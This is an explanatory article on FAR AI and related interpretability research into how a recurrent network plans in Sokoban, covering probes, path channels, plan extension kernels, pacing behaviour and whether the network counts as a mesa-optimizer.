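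"Best case" counts a step as a success if the intervention can produce any of the alternative moves. Suppose the agent is about to go up, and the researchers can make it go left but not right or down. The average for that step is one in three, but the best case is a full success. This figure is useful because some of the alternatives run into walls, and no plan would include them. But it also gives the method several chances. Three independent tries that each work 49.3% of the time would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, and three tries at 7.1% would do so in 20%. The reported best cases are close to those figures. Researchers can therefore usually divert the agent somehow (82.5%), but the 49.3% average is a fairer measure of how often they can send it where they choose.

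The low score for agent directions is compatible with Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the agent's walk more than 90% of the time, because the two tests differ. FAR AI's test included steps with and without pushes, while Bush and colleagues' levels isolated a choice between two walks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that signals about the agent's own movement matter only when it is not pushing a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also redirected the agent in a small level with one box and two equally good paths, where it consistently followed whichever path they wrote in with the agent-direction probe. The plan for the boxes seems to come first, and the agent's own path mostly follows from it.

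### What the extra thinking time prevents

FAR AI confirmed the 2019 result that thinking steps help. Six steps at the start raised the success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, and more steps brought no further gain. With the added steps, the agent solved 6.87% of all levels that it had failed without them, but failed 2.23% that it had solved. It also collected more reward on 19% of levels that it solved either way, and less on 5%.

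In one level, the agent moved immediately, pushed a box one square to the right, and then could not get another box to its target. After six thinking steps, it dealt with a different box first and solved the level. The averages are consistent with this example. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it placed its first three boxes later than it did without thinking time, but across all levels, thinking time was associated with placing every box sooner. The agent's failures without thinking time thus seem to come partly from pushing a convenient box before it has worked out what that push will block.

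This haste may be reasonable. Every step reduces the reward, so an agent that acts at once and occasionally ruins a level can earn more on average than one that always waits.

The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that medium levels are easier for the trained agent, and that it has also learned to take time when needed.

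### Pacing

FAR AI's agent sometimes walks back and forth before it touches a box. In one level it went down, up, down, up and down again, then solved the puzzle. When given six thinking steps first, it walked straight to the first box and played the same solution.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues searched the 50,000 medium validation levels for cycles, stretches of play that leave the whole board exactly as it was, and found 13,702. Most began within the first five steps of an episode, and about 75% of these early cycles disappeared when the agent had six thinking steps before its first move. The walking itself apparently contributed only time. When the researchers replaced each cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, no new cycle began for at least that many steps afterwards in 82% of cases. In at least 60%, the agent then passed through the same positions as it had after the original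 cycle, for 30 steps or more.

These results show that time can replace the cycles, but not yet that the agent paces because it needs time. An agent whose plan keeps changing might set off one way, turn around when the arrows flip and end up where it started. Waiting would remove those cycles too, because the plan would have settled before the agent moved. FAR AI found this sort of behaviour in its level with two equally good paths, where the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left.

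The probes give more direct evidence. On hard levels, the F1 of the box-direction probe rises by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. On medium levels, it rises by 1.40 and 0.84. The plan thus improves about 1.6 times as fast while the agent is pacing. The comparison uses steps from the same stage of an episode, which matters because plans improve most near the start. However, the two distributions overlap considerably, and the agent may simply pace on levels where its first plan is poor and has more room to improve.

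Pacing lowers the agent's return on levels it would have solved anyway. Six paced steps add 0.6 in penalties, or slightly less after discounting, and delay everything that follows, which multiplies later rewards by 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. A 30-step solution in which the boxes reach their targets at roughly even intervals has a discounted return of about 4.5 from the start of the episode, but only about 3.2 if six paced steps come first. If the agent instead places three boxes and then wanders until step 120, the return is about −1.3. Rescuing such a level by pacing therefore gains about 4.5, while pacing needlessly loses about 1.3. On these figures, pacing raises the average return only if the agent rescues at least one level for every three or four on which it paces needlessly.

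On medium levels, six thinking steps let the agent solve only about one more level for every eleven it solves without them, so pacing on every level would lose reward, even allowing for some shorter solutions. If training reinforced pacing, it must have done so selectively. The agent makes about one cycle for every four medium levels, which is compatible with that.

FAR AI also retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for a no-op than for a move, and no-ops replaced the cycles. This is the best evidence that the agent benefits from delay, since training preserved the delay and removed the walking. The result is less informative about the original agent, which received the full penalty for delaying. Some of that agent's cycles also look accidental, since a quarter of the early ones remain after it is given six thinking steps. In the smaller DRC(1,1), which plans less well, the share is about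 40%.

FAR AI also did not find a clear internal signal for pacing. A probe trained to tell whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this to mean that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. It may not need to, because a policy that avoids pushing boxes while the arrows are still changing would produce much the same behaviour.

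## How the network's weights build a plan (2025–2026)

Probes can reveal a plan and even change it, but they don't show how the network forms it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI studied the weights of their DRC(3,3). They presented the result, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The weights are the same on every level, so an explanation based on them should also hold on untested levels.

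### Channels that hold the plan

The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and identified 59 as path channels. A path channel is active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. A box-right channel, for example, is active on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels mark these squares with strongly negative values instead of positive ones, and many are offset from the board by a square or two.

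Twenty of the 59 channels follow box pushes in one direction, 10 follow the agent's own steps, and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark targets and boxes, eight carry the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the board and the agent's future moves. The predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. Predictions from the board alone had average correlations of 0.21 and 0.13.

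Path channels also carry information about roughly when a move will happen. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If boxes must leave the same square twice, the network can store the first push in a short-term channel and the second in a long-term one, then transfer the second to the short-term channel once the first is over. The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded could show only the next push from each square.

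The researchers then tested how much the network depends on these channels. They erased what a group of channels had accumulated over earlier moves, leaving only what a single step of computation could supply. On medium levels, this cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they did the same to a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. They also edited the box-movement channels to change what the agent did, and succeeded 86.3% of the time.

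### From two routes to one

In the invented example below, a box (`$`) can reach a target (`.`) by two routes of six pushes each. Each arrow shows the direction in which the agent would push the box off that square. The researchers used a level with the same kind of choice.

```
$ → → ↓
↓ # # ↓
↓ # # ↓
→ → → .
```

The network starts planning from both the boxes and the targets. FAR AI's encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine it with the weights that follow it into single filters, nine squares wide, that map the image directly to the channels. The filters for box-right channels activate squares to the right of a box. They also activate squares to the left of a target, because a box pushed right from there would approach the target. The box-down filters do the same below boxes and above targets. In the example, this gives two short segments at the box and two at the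 target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies at every square. If a square is active in a box-right channel, a linear extension kernel activates the next square to the right. Another kernel can extend a segment backwards from the target. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. In the example, they join the top row to the column on the right. Their weights are smaller, so a segment tends to run straight until something stops it.

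The extension kernels alone would extend a segment through targets and walls. The encoder and the channels that mark objects prevent this by adding negative values at those squares. In one box-right channel, the researchers showed that the kernels extend activation onto the squares of the box and the target, and the negative values cancel it.

Once the segments meet, both routes are active, but the box can't go right and down at once. The weights between short-term channels for different directions are negative, so these channels suppress each other on the same square. In the researchers' level, the two routes began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one shut off the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels are not involved in this suppression, so the network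 can keep a plan for later.

To push a box down, the agent must first walk to the square above it, so the weights from one box-down channel to an agent-down channel copy the route one square higher. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk to the box. Four more channels, one for each direction, pick out the next move, and the pool-and-inject shortcut copies the result across the board for the output layer to read. Guez and colleagues had found that a DRC without this shortcut reached the same score, so such a network must handle the last stage differently.

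The kernels are this regular only on average. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels between box-down channels, most did not have the ideal pattern. The average may still describe the channels' combined effect well, because their contributions add up.

### Backing out of a dead end

The same kernels can remove part of a plan. Suppose a route goes right, down, and right again into a wall. The wall puts a negative value at the end of the route. The backward kernel, which normally extends a plan from the target towards the box, carries this negative value back along the route and erases its last few squares. The plan can then extend in another direction from the remaining squares. Unlike a conventional search program, which backtracks by returning to a stored earlier position, the network keeps no such record.

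In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues show a three-segment route that the network abandons in this way. When they removed the negative activations, the agent ignored the wall.

They also tested the mechanism on a larger sample by turning negative values positive. They counted the intervention as a success if the neighbouring square of the plan then kept its activation, which happened in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term channels also use negative values for the competition between directions and for avoiding deadlocks, so the sample included many values unrelated to backtracking. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not repeat the test without those values. The evidence for backtracking is therefore much stronger for distant moves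 than for imminent ones.

### When the competition appears

The researchers also examined saved copies of the network from different stages of training. They compared $s$, the average weight from the channels for one direction to themselves, with $c$, the average weight to channels for other directions:

$$\text{competition} = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

This measure rose from −1 to +1 by 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. It equals +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, however small they are, so weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same result as the final values of roughly 0.5 and −0.2. The competition had the right form by 19 million steps but kept growing stronger for much of the remaining training.

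Four more DRC(3,3) networks, each with different random starting weights, also developed short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels. Most of these networks showed the same pattern of competition. A program labeled their channels with an F1 of 73.7% for box and agent channels, so its counts of 28 to 36 path channels per network are approximate.

### Larger boards

If the network builds plans by applying the same local rules at every square, it should be able to plan on larger boards than it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues had tried this in their earlier paper. The convolutional layers accept a board of any size, but the output layer accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so the team replaced the output layer with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next move from the third layer.

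On medium levels, the probe chose the same move as the original output layer 77.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would reproduce a whole 30-move solution less than once in a thousand attempts. The agent can still solve levels because a different move is often just as good, and because it can plan again from wherever it ends up.

With this probe and a limit of 1,000 steps, the network solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions and 38 of 203 levels (19%) that were larger in only one. It solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) from the same collection that fit its usual board, which suggests that many levels in the collection are hard for it regardless of size.

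A simpler test isolates the effect of distance by using zig-zag levels, where the route is obvious but long. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 but none at 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The path channels suggest why, since the plan in them faded after 10 to 15 squares on a 40-by-40 level. The network had never needed to plan much further on its training levels. As a rough illustration, if each square passed on 85% of its activation, the plan would fall to 9% of its initial strength after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, and the plan would stop fading.

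When the researchers multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reports success on a 40-by-40 level that requires backtracking, but its main text and appendix give different factors for that level. The appendix gives 1.2, and one of its figures shows the network failing at 1.4, with its plan stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changing chaotically. A factor that preserves a good path over long distances probably preserves bad ones too.

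This is good evidence for the account of the weights, because the account led to a repair that extra thinking time could not achieve. The account fits less well with the finding that scaling only the kernels of the path channels, which are supposed to hold the plan, was less effective than scaling all the recurrent weights.

### Does the network search?

FAR AI's papers differ on whether the DRC performs search. In the 2025 revision of their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They had found no probe for the value of each plan, and no correlation between how much thinking steps helped on a level and how many positions A* examined there. They had seen one plan replace another, but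 had never seen two plans at once.

Bush and colleagues had thought similar arrows strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. They took changes of route as a sign that the agent was evaluating its plans. But they supported this only with examples, and an agent can change its route without comparing two options.

Studying the weights answers part of the question by showing that the network generates rival plans. In the level with two equal routes, it represents both and then selects one. The comparison with A* also looks less important now. A* examines positions one at a time, while the network extends all its segments at once, so there was little reason to expect the same levels to require a lot of computation from both.

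It is harder to tell whether the network evaluates its plans. Evaluating a plan requires some prediction of its result, and the extension kernels make part of that prediction. They encode, for instance, that pushing a box to the right moves it to the next square, but they do not compute the whole resulting board. The researchers also argue that a path's activation strength works like a value function, because it spreads along the path and determines which path the network chooses.

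One experiment shows what this strength measures. The researchers used a level with a 13-step path and a 7-step path from a box to a target, and wrote both into the network's starting state, each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-step path. When they left the 13-step path three squares from completion and the 7-step path two, the network chose the 7-step path.

The network thus favours the path that connects first or, if two connect at the same time, the one with the stronger activation on arrival. In normal play this is usually the shorter path, because paths grow at about the same speed. But the activations do not encode length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step and the longer path therefore earns at least 0.6 less. A value function normally estimates future reward, so it would include this easily calculated difference, but path strength omits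 it.

The paper's title and abstract became more cautious between versions. The first version, from June 2025, was titled *Interpreting learned search: finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban*. The final title mentions neither search nor a value function, and the final abstract describes "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm". The argument about value remains in the body, and the conference slides list "sort of a value function".

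### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The claim about mesa-optimizers was not weakened in the same way. The ICLR paper says that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and presents this network as an example. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself pursues a goal by internal optimization. Researchers worry that this goal may differ from the one it was trained on, even if the model behaves well in training. Taufeeque and colleagues had applied the term to the network in *Pacing Outside the Box* before anyone traced its planning through the weights.

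The slides define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network meets this definition if "connects first, with the strongest activation" counts as a criterion. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more strictly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), as a system that searches for options that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents.

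The 13-step experiment fits two interpretations. The researchers conclude that the network actually prefers the plan closest to completion, which would make it a mesa-optimizer with a slightly wrong but harmless goal. Alternatively, the network may represent no preference between plans, and one plan wins only because of how the activations spread and compete. Since any winning plan can be described as the one that scored highest, showing that an objective determines the choice would require researchers to find where the network represents it, change it, and show that the change makes a different plan win.

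FAR AI had met a similar problem in a simpler network, which solves mazes by marking dead ends until only the route between two points remains. *A recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a report on this work, which led to the Sokoban studies, calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but one with too limited a range of goals to be of much use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network does more, since it chooses between routes and must avoid irreversible mistakes. But its goal is still to connect boxes to targets, and nobody has shown that it could plan for anything else.

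There is also evidence that the race does not fully explain how the agent plans. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, the agent, given time, avoids sealing off one box with another. Something in the network must therefore let the plan for one box depend on where another has to go. The account of the path channels does not explain this mechanism, which would be a better candidate for real evaluation than path strength.

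On present evidence, the network searches in a limited sense. It builds several partial plans, prunes them and selects among them. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is defensible under the definition in the slides, but the experiments do not show that it has the explicit objective the original definition requires.

### What the account leaves out

The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, moves another box, and returns to the first, apparently to save steps. The researchers say they cannot explain how it decides when to switch. They also note that a small change to an obstacle or to the agent's position can change the chosen plan for no evident reason, and not always for the better.

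Their analysis covers one architecture and one game. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban and in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, so learned plans are probably not limited to this combination. It is unknown whether those networks build their plans with anything like extension kernels.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) examines what memory contributes to such planning by comparing networks modelled on the DRC with and without memory between moves. On Sokoban, the best network with memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best one without, which had eight. A shallower network with memory began with a less complete plan than a deeper one but caught up over the next few moves, as would be expected if the network stores partial paths and keeps extending them.

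The methods may not transfer to language models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of how small language models commit early to a later word, points out that the Sokoban research concerns networks trained for planning. The DRC was rewarded only for success at Sokoban, but planning is very useful in that game, whereas a language model learns from text of every kind. In the language-model study, methods that read and edit a model's main stream of activations worked for factual recall but failed for planning. The Sokoban researchers also had the advantage that each position in the network's grid corresponds to a square of the board.
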